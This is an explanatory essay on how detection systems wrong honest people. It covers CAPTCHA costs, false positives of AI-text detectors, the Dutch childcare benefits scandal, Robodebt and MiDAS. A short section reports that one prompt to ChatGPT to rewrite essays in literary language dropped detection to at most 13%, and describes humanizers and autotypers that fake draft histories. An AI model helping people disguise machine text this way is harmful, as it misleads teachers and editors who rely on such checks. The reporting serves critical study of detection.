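In the pass-mark example, if cheating cost undeserving applicants only 0.05 per point, they could add 40 points, and the gatekeeper would need a pass mark of 100 to keep them all out. Honest effort would still cost 0.1 per point, so honest applicants could reach 100 only if they started with at least 80. Those who started between 60 and 79 would lose places they deserved.

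CAPTCHAs rarely shut out honest people completely, because most can try again. Honest people mainly lose time, and older people tend to lose more of it. Searles and colleagues found that solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds for each year of age, or 4.5 seconds between the ages of 20 and 70.

Some people also give up. In a follow-up test, 174 of the 574 participants who started a paid task abandoned it. Those who had to solve CAPTCHAs while creating an account were more than twice as likely to quit as those who were told the task was to solve CAPTCHAs. Doubling the pay halved the dropout rate in the account-creation version, so some may have left because the task was long or badly paid, but ordinary websites don't pay visitors to continue.

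CAPTCHAs haven't steadily become more burdensome. The reCAPTCHA checkbox, which analyses a visitor's behaviour, took most people under five seconds, less time than distorted-text tests. Using behaviour as evidence made the test easier for most honest users, even though bots learned to imitate that too. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 users, nevertheless concluded that websites should stop using that version of reCAPTCHA.

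Newer puzzles restored the human advantage for a while. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) left out the older formats that simple programs could solve. People solved 93.3% of its puzzles, and every AI agent did much worse. In *HLL* (2026), Song, Su and colleagues tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on average, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74%, and the weakest model solved 9%. The two studies used different puzzles, so their scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that attackers with the best models have nearly caught up with people again.

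### Detectors of AI-written text

Teachers and editors use another kind of detector to find AI-written text. Many early versions measured how predictable the words were, because language models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language often choose likely words too.

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays non-native speakers wrote for TOEFL, an English-language exam. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that asking ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more native greatly reduced the false positives, and that simplifying the American essays increased them.

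The same method also helped cheats avoid detection. When the researchers told ChatGPT to rewrite its own college admission essays in more literary language, detection rates fell from as much as 100% to at most 13%. A cheat needed only one extra instruction to disguise an AI-written essay, while an honest student who wanted the same protection had to have a machine rewrite their own work.

Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, still cited the 2023 result's figure of 61% as evidence that detectors are failing. But the leading detectors have changed a great deal since 2023. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied to the original study that its tool treated non-native writers significantly differently only in texts under 300 words. The paper also mentions reports of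 detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI, but describes this evidence as anecdotal.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and on AI-written versions of them. The three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged 0% to 2.4% of the human passages, depending on the kind of text, while the fourth, an older open-source detector, flagged 31% to 78%. The researchers had tuned each detector's threshold on these same texts, so the detectors would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

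Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial products at their default settings. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 passages by established writers, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the AI passages generated from a simple prompt. When the AI had five samples of an author's work to imitate, they missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, and about a quarter of those of scientific writing.

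The detectors let more disguised text through without flagging more honest writers, as a gatekeeper with a fixed limit on false positives would. Jabarian and Imas recommended this kind of limit, set strictest where false accusations do the most damage.

Unlike those two studies, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) focused on people writing in a second language. It used 135,389 manuscripts from an editing service that employs one of the three researchers, and compared each author's original with a professional editor's corrected version. On originals from 2018 to 2022, before students and academics commonly used AI to write, six of the 13 publicly available detectors flagged at least 88% as AI-written, while four others flagged fewer than 1%. These manuscripts were all human-written, so the results don't show whether those four detectors would have caught any AI text.

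Paid editing lowered the false positive rates of some detectors and raised those of others. The rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE but rose from 19.9% to 27.3% for LastDE+. An author who doesn't know which detector a journal or university uses can't tell whether paying an editor will make an accusation less likely.

Even a low false positive rate can worry a student who submits a lot of work. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays at random, someone who hands in 40 has about a one in three chance of at least one false accusation. In practice, the mistakes probably cluster on students whose style resembles a machine's, so most students face less risk than this and a few face much more.

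The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reports that even honest students are often willing to protect themselves by paying $10 to $20 a month for apps that scan their essays and rewrite suspicious passages. Over a nine-month academic year, that is $90 to $180. This expense is a social burden in the sense of Milli and colleagues, and no detector's error rate includes it. Some companies sell both detectors to teachers and evasion tools to students.

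Many teachers now also check a document's version history, since a thousand words that appear all at once may have come from a chatbot. Software companies responded by selling "autotypers", which fake a normal version history by entering AI-written text slowly and adding typos and corrections. Honest students, meanwhile, may feel obliged to keep records of their drafts.

Rewriting tools may even increase the risk for an honest student. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most AI text after it had gone through a "humanizer", a tool that disguises machine writing. If a student runs an honest essay through a similar tool, parts of it become machine-written, and a good detector may flag them. Whether that counts as a false positive depends on how much AI help the university allows.

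The problem reaches beyond universities. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports on writers who say that editors used detectors and then falsely accused them of using AI.

Students get only limited protection from running their work through a detector before submitting it. To Vima's *Students are humanizing their writing by putting it through AI* describes Claire Krieger, a Fordham University student who checks all her papers this way. One detector flagged only some quotations in an English paper. Her professor used a different detector, which flagged a sentence that Krieger says she wrote herself, and she had to meet the professor to explain.

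## How did fraud by a few lead to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of a missing signature. The authority had cracked down after childminding agencies and a criminal gang defrauded the benefits system, so this case comes closer to the hypothesis than Michigan's MiDAS or Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, reconstructs the events from documents and sworn testimony.

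### Paying first and checking later

The Netherlands introduced a childcare allowance in 2005 that covers part of parents' childcare costs. Parents with low incomes get the most, but everyone has to pay a share, called the personal contribution. The tax authority's benefits department paid the allowance in advance, based on what parents expected to need. It had no adequate computer system until 2011, so it could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later.

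This design hurt honest parents even when nobody suspected them of anything. Maaike van Tuyll, a former director of childcare policy, testified that a parent who misjudged the hours by half an hour a day could owe €1,200 at the end of the year. She said that 15% of parents faced high repayment demands even if they met all the criteria.

The Council of State, which advises on bills and also contains the highest administrative court, had recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused because it wanted the department to process the huge number of payments mechanically, and exceptions would have slowed it down.

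Paying before checking also helped fraudsters. In NCF's *Het verhaal van het CAF-team* (2023), Albert van der Smissen, who chaired the tax officials' union, argued that lawmakers had found it cheaper to accept large-scale fraud than to pay for enough staff to prevent it. Van der Smissen was defending the union's members, but Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister from 2010 to 2014, also told the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry that politicians had ordered the department to pay without checking first. A gatekeeper may reasonably accept some fraud to spare honest people trouble, but this policy only delayed the trouble, because the department later asked honest people to return money they had already spent on childcare.

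### The childminding agencies

In 2009 the tax authority investigated suspected fraud at several large childminding agencies, including De Appelbloesem, which parents could use without paying the personal contribution the rules required. Weekers's briefing papers described many of the irregularities there as malicious, but added that smooth-talking intermediaries had deceived some of the parents. According to NCF, some agencies used parents' personal details to claim money without the parents' knowledge.

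An agency's clients could therefore include both cheats and victims, and missing payments looked much the same in either case. The two groups were hard to tell apart because the agencies mixed them together, not because individual cheats had learned to look honest.

The department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cut the allowance to zero when a parent had not paid the contribution. The lawyer recommended assessing each case and paying a reduced allowance, but called the stricter approach "arguable". The department chose the stricter approach without putting the decision to politicians, and sought court rulings to confirm it.

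In November 2010 an MP proposed a motion asking the government to reclaim the money from the fraudsters instead of from parents who had acted in good faith, and parliament later passed it. Weekers and the social affairs minister replied that parents were responsible for their own claims and could sue the agency. De Appelbloesem had gone bankrupt six months earlier, but Weekers said he had not known that.

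In December 2012 Weekers agreed to a gentler plan to reclaim only the unpaid contributions. The Council of State then ruled that the department had been right to cut one parent's allowance to zero, and in February 2013 Weekers accepted his officials' new advice to reclaim everything. Parents who wrote to the social affairs minister about the case faced demands ranging from just over €8,000 to more than €30,000.

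### The Bulgarian fraud

In the spring of 2013, the media exposed a gang that had used fake addresses to collect housing benefit and healthcare allowance. Politicians and journalists called it the "Bulgarian fraud". NCF considers the term stigmatising and adds that the main suspect was not Bulgarian. The gang had exploited the practice of paying first and checking later, but neither payment was the childcare benefit at the centre of the scandal.

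The government reacted quickly. Weekers visited the benefits department and told its staff that "enough is enough". In June the cabinet set up an anti-fraud committee under Prime Minister Mark Rutte, whose officials advised him to tell other ministers that "everything, but everything must be done to limit fraud". Weekers warned parliament that extra checks could make law-abiding people wait longer for their money. Childcare payments did arrive late after the government began to require one bank account number per application, and Weekers resigned over the delays in January 2014.

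The benefits department also received €25 million a year for extra checks, which paid for about 100 more staff. In return, it had to recover the same amount each year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly. This arrangement, which officials called the "fraud business case", lasted until 2019. In late 2018, the department took staff off parents' objections and had them carry out checks to meet the target. It then had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks.

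In February 2014 senior officials openly lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from serious doubt about a claim to reasonable doubt. Gerard Blankestijn, the department's director, told the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry that staff were under great pressure to tackle fraud and that he had thought fraud was very widespread. That belief could explain the lower threshold even if fraud was rarer than he thought.

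### From suspicion to debt

A parent could come under suspicion when a computer program, called the risk classification model, selected their application for extra checks. Staff then checked the application by hand and could ask for more documents. The model was trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was improper and discriminatory, at least between March 2016 and October 2018.

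The model learned from applications labelled correct or incorrect, rather than honest or fraudulent. Such a model may become good at finding people who struggle with forms. That would be useful if officials then helped those people correct their claims, but it was dangerous in a system that could treat a mistake as fraud.

Parents could also come under suspicion because of the agency they used. In August 2013 the tax authority set up a team called CAF to investigate the organisers of fraud. It had the equivalent of about 12 full-time staff, according to NCF. CAF could not stop anyone's benefits itself, but it passed its findings to the benefits department, which often responded by stopping payments to all of an agency's clients. Parents had until a set date to prove they were entitled to the money. The department used this method extensively until mid-2016.

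The best-known case, CAF 11, began in 2011, when a municipal health service sent two tips about an agency called Dadim. Investigators visited 16 childminders in late 2013. On 10 April 2014, officials decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents, giving inadequate reasons or none on the order form. Investigators did not visit the agency itself until late May. They then consulted prosecutors and the tax authority's criminal investigators, and concluded there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim.

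The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, found in 2017 that the department had ended the allowances of 232 parents in the case. It had also told almost all of them to repay what they had received since 2012. It did not tell them which documents were missing or wrong, so they could hardly challenge the decision. Some waited two years for a reply to their objections.

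The debts were so large because of the "all-or-nothing" rule the department adopted in 2009. If a parent failed to pay part of the contribution or made an administrative error, the department reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A member of the inquiry said that some parents had to repay up to 25 times their own contribution. At that ratio, a parent who received €10,000 and did not pay a €400 contribution would owe €10,000. The poorest parents usually faced the largest demands because they had received the largest allowances.

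Normally, people who owed money to the department could ask for a personal payment plan based on what they could afford. After two years they could stop paying, although the authority could deduct the remaining debt from their benefits and tax refunds for another three years. But officials refused this plan if they thought the debt had probably arisen from malice or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which for a debt of €30,000 meant €1,250 a month. If they failed to pay, the authority could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. Being labelled this way could also prevent them from getting debt counselling.

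Officials attached this label readily. They rejected about two-thirds of requests for personal payment plans because of it, often without a second person reviewing the decision. A common reason for the label was that a parent had been late in reporting that childcare had stopped. In 2016 an internal memo proposed applying the label automatically to anyone who had to repay more than €3,000, so that staff could clear 7,000 requests quickly. The inquiry could not establish whether anyone acted on the proposal.

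### Why the courts and ministers did not stop it

Parents who appealed often lost, because the Council of State accepted the all-or-nothing rule and did not ask whether the demands were proportionate. It did not change its interpretation of the law until October 2019, and officials meanwhile treated its rulings as proof that they had no choice. Professor Marseille, a legal expert, told the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry that the courts would have accepted a gentler policy, but Professor Zijlstra, another legal expert, thought the rulings had left the department almost no room to adopt one.

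Ministers could have changed the law. In late 2014 tax officials proposed basing the allowance on the costs parents had actually paid, which would in effect have meant reclaiming only the missing contributions. Officials at the social affairs ministry rejected the idea, and their minister, Lodewijk Asscher, said he never received it.

In March 2017 an adviser in the benefits department, Ms Palmen, reviewed the CAF 11 case and recommended compensating the parents. Her managers instead asked the parents for more documents. The Ombudsman publicly recommended compensation that August. A month later the junior finance minister, Eric Wiebes, told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. The government decided to compensate the parents only after journalists and MPs asked further questions in 2019, and in December it replaced the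 all-or-nothing rule with proportionate payments.

### How many of the parents were cheating?

When the tax authority's leaders evaluated the CAF team in February 2014, its managing director, Hans Blokpoel, said that 80% of the people it dealt with were "bad" and 20% were "good". Blokpoel told the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry that he had assumed these figures without any particular evidence and had meant them as a warning that innocent people would suffer. The head of the tax authority accepted the approach anyway. If the estimate had been right, about 60 of the 302 parents in CAF 11 would have been innocent.

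By the end of 2019, the government had compensated 280 of 287 CAF 11 parents, or 98%. This suggests that the officials' estimate was badly wrong for that group. However, the government was compensating the parents for biased treatment as a group, so the payments do not prove that each parent had met every condition for the allowance.

Officials' presentations on De Parel, another childcare organisation, stated that 87% of its parents had no right to the allowance, even after the department had considered their objections. That figure cannot measure fraud, because under the all-or-nothing rule an honest parent who had paid only part of the contribution also had no right to the allowance. Wiebes left a meeting about the case believing that the parents were "thoroughly malicious". The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, said in NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary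 hearings on benefits scandal* (2023), "The government applies the word fraud to anyone who makes a misstep."

Between 2012 and 2019, officials found 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence, the harshest label they applied. Reviewers later checked a random sample of these decisions and judged 94% unjustified by the standards of 2020. Some of the people may still have cheated, because the reviewers also counted a decision as unjustified if officials had failed to record their reasons properly or explain them to the parent.

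Estimates of the number of victims have grown. The 2020 inquiry put the figure at around 10,000 families, according to Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021), whereas DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) put the number of wrongly accused parents in the tens of thousands. Some parents lost their jobs, homes or marriages. The government resigned in January 2021, and DutchNews.nl (2021) reported a pledge of at least €30,000 in compensation for each family.

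Social workers also removed between 2,000 and 3,000 children from affected families. DutchNews.nl's *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025) reports that a special committee concluded the scandal had played a crucial role in these removals. The committee spoke to 35 children and 61 parents, all volunteers, so their experiences may not be typical.

### How much of the harm came from the algorithm?

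The risk model influenced whom officials checked, and its use of nationality was wrong in itself, even towards people who kept their benefits. But the accusations against parents in the CAF 11 and De Appelbloesem cases did not depend on an algorithm. The CAF 11 case began with tips from a health service, and officials ordered the group stop. The De Appelbloesem investigation started two years before the department had the computer system it needed to run automated checks on a large scale.

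The law and the officials who applied it determined what happened after a parent was flagged. For the parent with the unpaid €400, a proportionate rule would have limited the debt to €400, even if the model had selected that parent unfairly. The all-or-nothing rule made the debt 25 times as large, and once labelled malicious, the parent could no longer repay it slowly. A more accurate model would have sent fewer honest parents into this process, but it would not have helped those whose agency was under investigation.

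The 2020 inquiry is little help in working out exactly how much of the harm the model caused, because its remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles that used nationality. It blamed lawmakers for writing inflexible rules, the tax authority for treating parents as a group and the courts for failing to protect them. Parliament then asked a second committee to explain how this could have happened. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), that committee's report, covered the use of personal data. It found that flaws in how agencies selected people for checks had made certain groups more likely to be suspected, and that sharing unsubstantiated risk scores had made the consequences worse.

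The second committee gave at least as much weight to human decisions. It found that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes, and that MPs and journalists had helped drive the tougher policy. It also criticised arrangements like the €25 million business case, because the prospect of recovering money encouraged agencies to look for fraud where there was none. It warned that the same patterns still existed.

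### Did the fraudsters cause the tightening?

The case for blaming the fraudsters rests mainly on events in 2013 and 2014. The tax authority created its anti-fraud management team in direct response to the Bulgarian fraud, and that team set up CAF and lowered the threshold from serious to reasonable doubt. According to NCF, the department reclaimed money much less often before 2013, when it had too few staff to check many claims. The strict 2009 rule also began as a response to suspected fraud at the childminding agencies.

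However, the government had started to tighten its benefits policy well before the gang made the news. The coalition agreement of 2010 promised to recover all benefits awarded incorrectly. The country was in a deep economic crisis, and Weekers told the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry that the finance minister had warned against spending more than €2.5 billion on childcare allowance. In 2011 the government announced fines for fraud of up to 100% of the sum involved. A further law, which took effect in January 2013, tightened checks on childcare allowance and was supposed to bring in €25 million a year.

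The Bulgarian fraud therefore explains the surge in enforcement better than it explains the treatment of each parent. Without the fraud, the department would probably have investigated fewer families, but those it investigated would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule. The national compensation scheme covers parents who got into difficulty before 2013 as well.

There is also little sign that the fraudsters adapted to a detector. The gang could use fake addresses because the department hardly checked anything before paying. Weekers's most important new measure targeted this weakness by requiring more checks before payment, especially on people the tax authority had no records of. Stopping the allowances of hundreds of parents who used the same childminding agency did not help expose fake addresses.

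The clearest way around the rules was legal. In December 2012, the Council of State noted in a ruling that a parent could keep the allowance if the childminder returned the personal contribution as an agreed gift. Officials called this a "leak" because it still allowed free childcare. Asscher was asked whether to tighten the law but left it unchanged, because the court had approved such gifts if people recorded them properly. So parents who knew how to word a gift agreement could have free childcare, while those who had trusted their agency had to pay back the whole allowance.

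## Were attackers the cause of Robodebt and MiDAS?

In the Netherlands, fraud came before the crackdown on parents. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS also led to false accusations on a large scale, but there is little sign that cheats had learned to evade either government's earlier checks. Both governments had records that showed how much people had earned but not when, so they guessed the timing and left people to prove the guess wrong.

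Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and reclaimed welfare benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) processed unemployment benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, it could issue a fraud finding against a claimant without human review.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in it. Employers told the tax office only the total they had paid someone over a period that could be as long as a financial year. Robodebt's software divided this total equally among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme. If the average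 was high enough to reduce the benefit, the Department of Human Services demanded the difference back unless the person could show that the average was wrong.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The employer's total of A$26,000 averages to A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. Under a simplified benefit rule, each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150 reduces the benefit by 50 cents. An income of A$1,000 would therefore reduce the benefit by half of A$850, or A$425. Over the 13 fortnights on benefits, averaging would produce a debt of A$5,525, although the person owes nothing.

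Someone else might earn A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hide it while on benefits. That person really does owe A$5,525, but the department's records look the same for both people.

| | Honest recipient | Dishonest recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Earned per fortnight while off benefits | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earned per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reported per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$0 |
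| Employer's total for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Debt according to averaging | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| Real debt | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The separation between these two people is zero, even though the cheat hasn't learned to imitate anyone. They look alike because an annual total doesn't show when they earned the money, and a few payslips would be enough to tell them apart.

Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few welfare recipients do. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert, analysed the government's data for a public inquiry into Robodebt and described the results in The Conversation. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments had a stable income over a financial year. Most of the others had large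 swings in income, and more than 80% had periods when they earned at least A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average.

Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit later helped to end the scheme, worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and claimed a student benefit for the second half. Averaging spread her wages into the months when she was studying.

### Making recipients disprove the debt

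The public inquiry, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that for years before Robodebt the department had compared tax records with reported income and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. They used averages only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

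Under Robodebt, the recipient had to do the investigating. The department sent a letter asking the person to go online and explain the mismatch. If the person did not reply, could not supply acceptable evidence or agreed that the employer's total was correct, the department averaged that total over the whole period. It did not warn those who agreed that it would do this. The department could also add a 10% penalty without showing that the person had broken any rule about reporting income.

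People often struggled to find evidence. Reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online, because dealing with them in person would have reduced the savings. Many former recipients never saw the letters, which went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked.

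Officials could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases, because only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The scheme also grew quickly. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. It was challenging as many people each week as its staff had previously reviewed in a year.

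### A savings target

The government that took office in 2013 had prioritised budget control and debt reduction. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Department of Human Services sent him the averaging proposal a month later. The government forecast in that year's budget that the package containing the proposal would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering overpayments from people who had misreported their income.

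The first stage covered 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years and was estimated to save A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, but officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant hundreds of thousands of debts. Staff had also reviewed the worst 20,000 or so cases from each year already, and those had probably yielded most of the money. The department turned out to have overestimated both the number of debts and their average size.

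Ministers often mentioned Robodebt together with Taskforce Integrity, which was part of the same package and used federal police officers to pursue welfare fraud. According to the evidence Holmes heard, welfare fraud was tiny. She added that nobody would have guessed this from what ministers of both main parties had said over the years.

### Legal advice and tribunal rulings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal sent to Morrison in February 2015 included a warning that the scheme would need new legislation, but by early March that warning was gone. The version that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the scheme would not change how the government assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

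The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet submission.

Averaging first attracted wide public attention in December 2016, when newspapers and social media carried many accounts of plainly wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an inquiry. The social services department obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that officials could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or court ruling. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and said that the scheme had since changed to give people a chance to correct the figures. In fact, the proposal had always included that chance. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson,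 a senior official in the department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited this report against their critics for the next two years.

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which ruled in a number of cases that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services disagreed but did not appeal. It followed the tribunal's instructions in each case and kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018, a law firm advised the social services department in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. That department neither had the opinion finalised nor acted on it.

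In 2019, a recipient named Masterton became the first person to challenge a debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated her debt from other evidence and reduced it to nothing, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. But the case led the department to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer, who concluded in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government settled Amato's case two months later, with a court declaration to the same effect, and stopped relying on averages alone.

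### Refunds and investigations

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel others' unpaid debts. A Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the scheme had produced A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 per person.

Recipients also brought a class action, and a first settlement paid them about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigators. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. Most recipients who chose a fixed sum should receive it by March 2027, but payments based on individual assessments will not begin until about mid-2028.

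About 125,000 people had registered for a share of the settlement, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. SBS put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, above the A$1.7 billion the package was meant to save. At the hearing, the judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices.

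The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not. The anti-corruption commission did not refer anyone for prosecution, because prosecutors could not have used key admissions the two made during its investigation.

Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, argued that the outcome cleared him of misleading Cabinet and supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. The department did use averages before 2015, but it then began to apply them automatically to anyone who could not disprove them.

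### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

MiDAS made a similar mistake about wages, but with a harsher result, because the agency treated the supposed overpayments as deliberate fraud. Lawson (2018), in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst. Inc*, a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, sets out the process as they described it:

1. MiDAS compared claimants' applications with employers' records and flagged any mismatch. It divided the wages someone had earned in a quarter equally among the weeks, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them.
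2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire to return within ten days. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information, but the form did not explain what had looked suspicious.
3. If the claimant chose certain answers or did not reply in time, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud.
4. It issued a demand for the benefits, plus penalties and interest.
5. If the claimant did not pay, the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

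For example, someone who earned $2,600 in four weeks and was then unemployed for nine weeks would appear to have earned $200 in each of the 13 weeks. The claimant's honest report of nine weeks without wages would look false.

Fraud requires an intention to deceive as well as an overpayment, and a missing questionnaire is poor evidence of intention. MiDAS searched the previous six years of claims, so many of the people it flagged had long since stopped receiving benefits. It sent the questionnaires to their online accounts, which they had little reason to check, and sometimes failed to send them.

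The penalty could be four times the disputed sum, on top of repayment. A claimant accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could therefore owe $10,000 before interest. One of the five claimants, Khadija Cole, first learned of the accusation from a letter demanding a $29,000 penalty, a year after she had received benefits. People had 30 days to contest a finding, according to Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin*, but those who did not know about it could not do so.

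Some people had already given the agency the information that would have cleared them. The Detroit Free Press obtained appeal rulings and internal documents suggesting that MiDAS had failed to import some records from the old computer system and could not read certain scanned documents. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Free Press article reprinted by Government Technology, described Robert Kester, a landscaping worker whom the agency accused of fraud even though he had truthfully reported quitting his job. A judge overturned the finding in April 2014 and blamed a glitch in the new system, but the agency did not stop the automatic findings until August 2015.

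Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules that led automatically to a fraud finding, but that his recommendations "went unheeded" (*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). The agency's director eventually switched off the automatic findings because staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. A month later, she was still arguing to the federal labour department that the rules allowed automatic findings.

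### What the 93% figure measures

The best-known figure about MiDAS is the 93% error rate from the agency's first review of its automatic fraud findings. The Associated Press reported that the agency reviewed 22,427 findings, upheld 1,462 and overturned 20,965. The rate is for this batch and counts a finding as wrong if the agency later reversed it.

It is not the false positive rate, which would be only about 2% if MiDAS had screened a million honest claimants.

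The figure also does not mean that 93% of these people had received the right amount of money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished a larger review in August 2017 and said that, in most of the cases it reversed, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). If this is correct, MiDAS was much better at detecting overpayments than at detecting fraud, and the agency would have been right much more often if it had treated these cases as honest mistakes and asked for repayment instead of accusing people of lying.

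| Fraud findings | Number | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then staff, final review | 22,589 | 44% |

MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the final review reversed 43,928 findings, or 70%. The review covered only people who had not appealed.

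Findings involving staff held up better, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the gap does not show how much difference staff made. Staff also worked with some of the same bad evidence. Partway through the review, the agency had overturned 6,872 of these findings, 72% of them because it had averaged wages over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have cheated, but the agency lacked adequate evidence that they had.

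State auditors had looked instead at people who appealed. Judges upheld the agency in only 8% of appealed fraud cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). They reversed, dismissed or modified the rest, or sent them back to the agency. This does not mean that 92% of the people MiDAS accused were innocent, because those with a good defence were probably more likely to appeal, and a judge who modifies a decision may leave part of it standing. Judges upheld 21% of the agency's decisions in appeals that did not involve fraud, so its problems went beyond how it detected fraud.

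### Penalties, refunds and lawsuits

The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million. A month earlier, the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases, to refund $21M*. Michigan also banned fraud findings based only on mismatches found by a computer, and agreed in a court settlement to stop collecting debts from the automatic findings.

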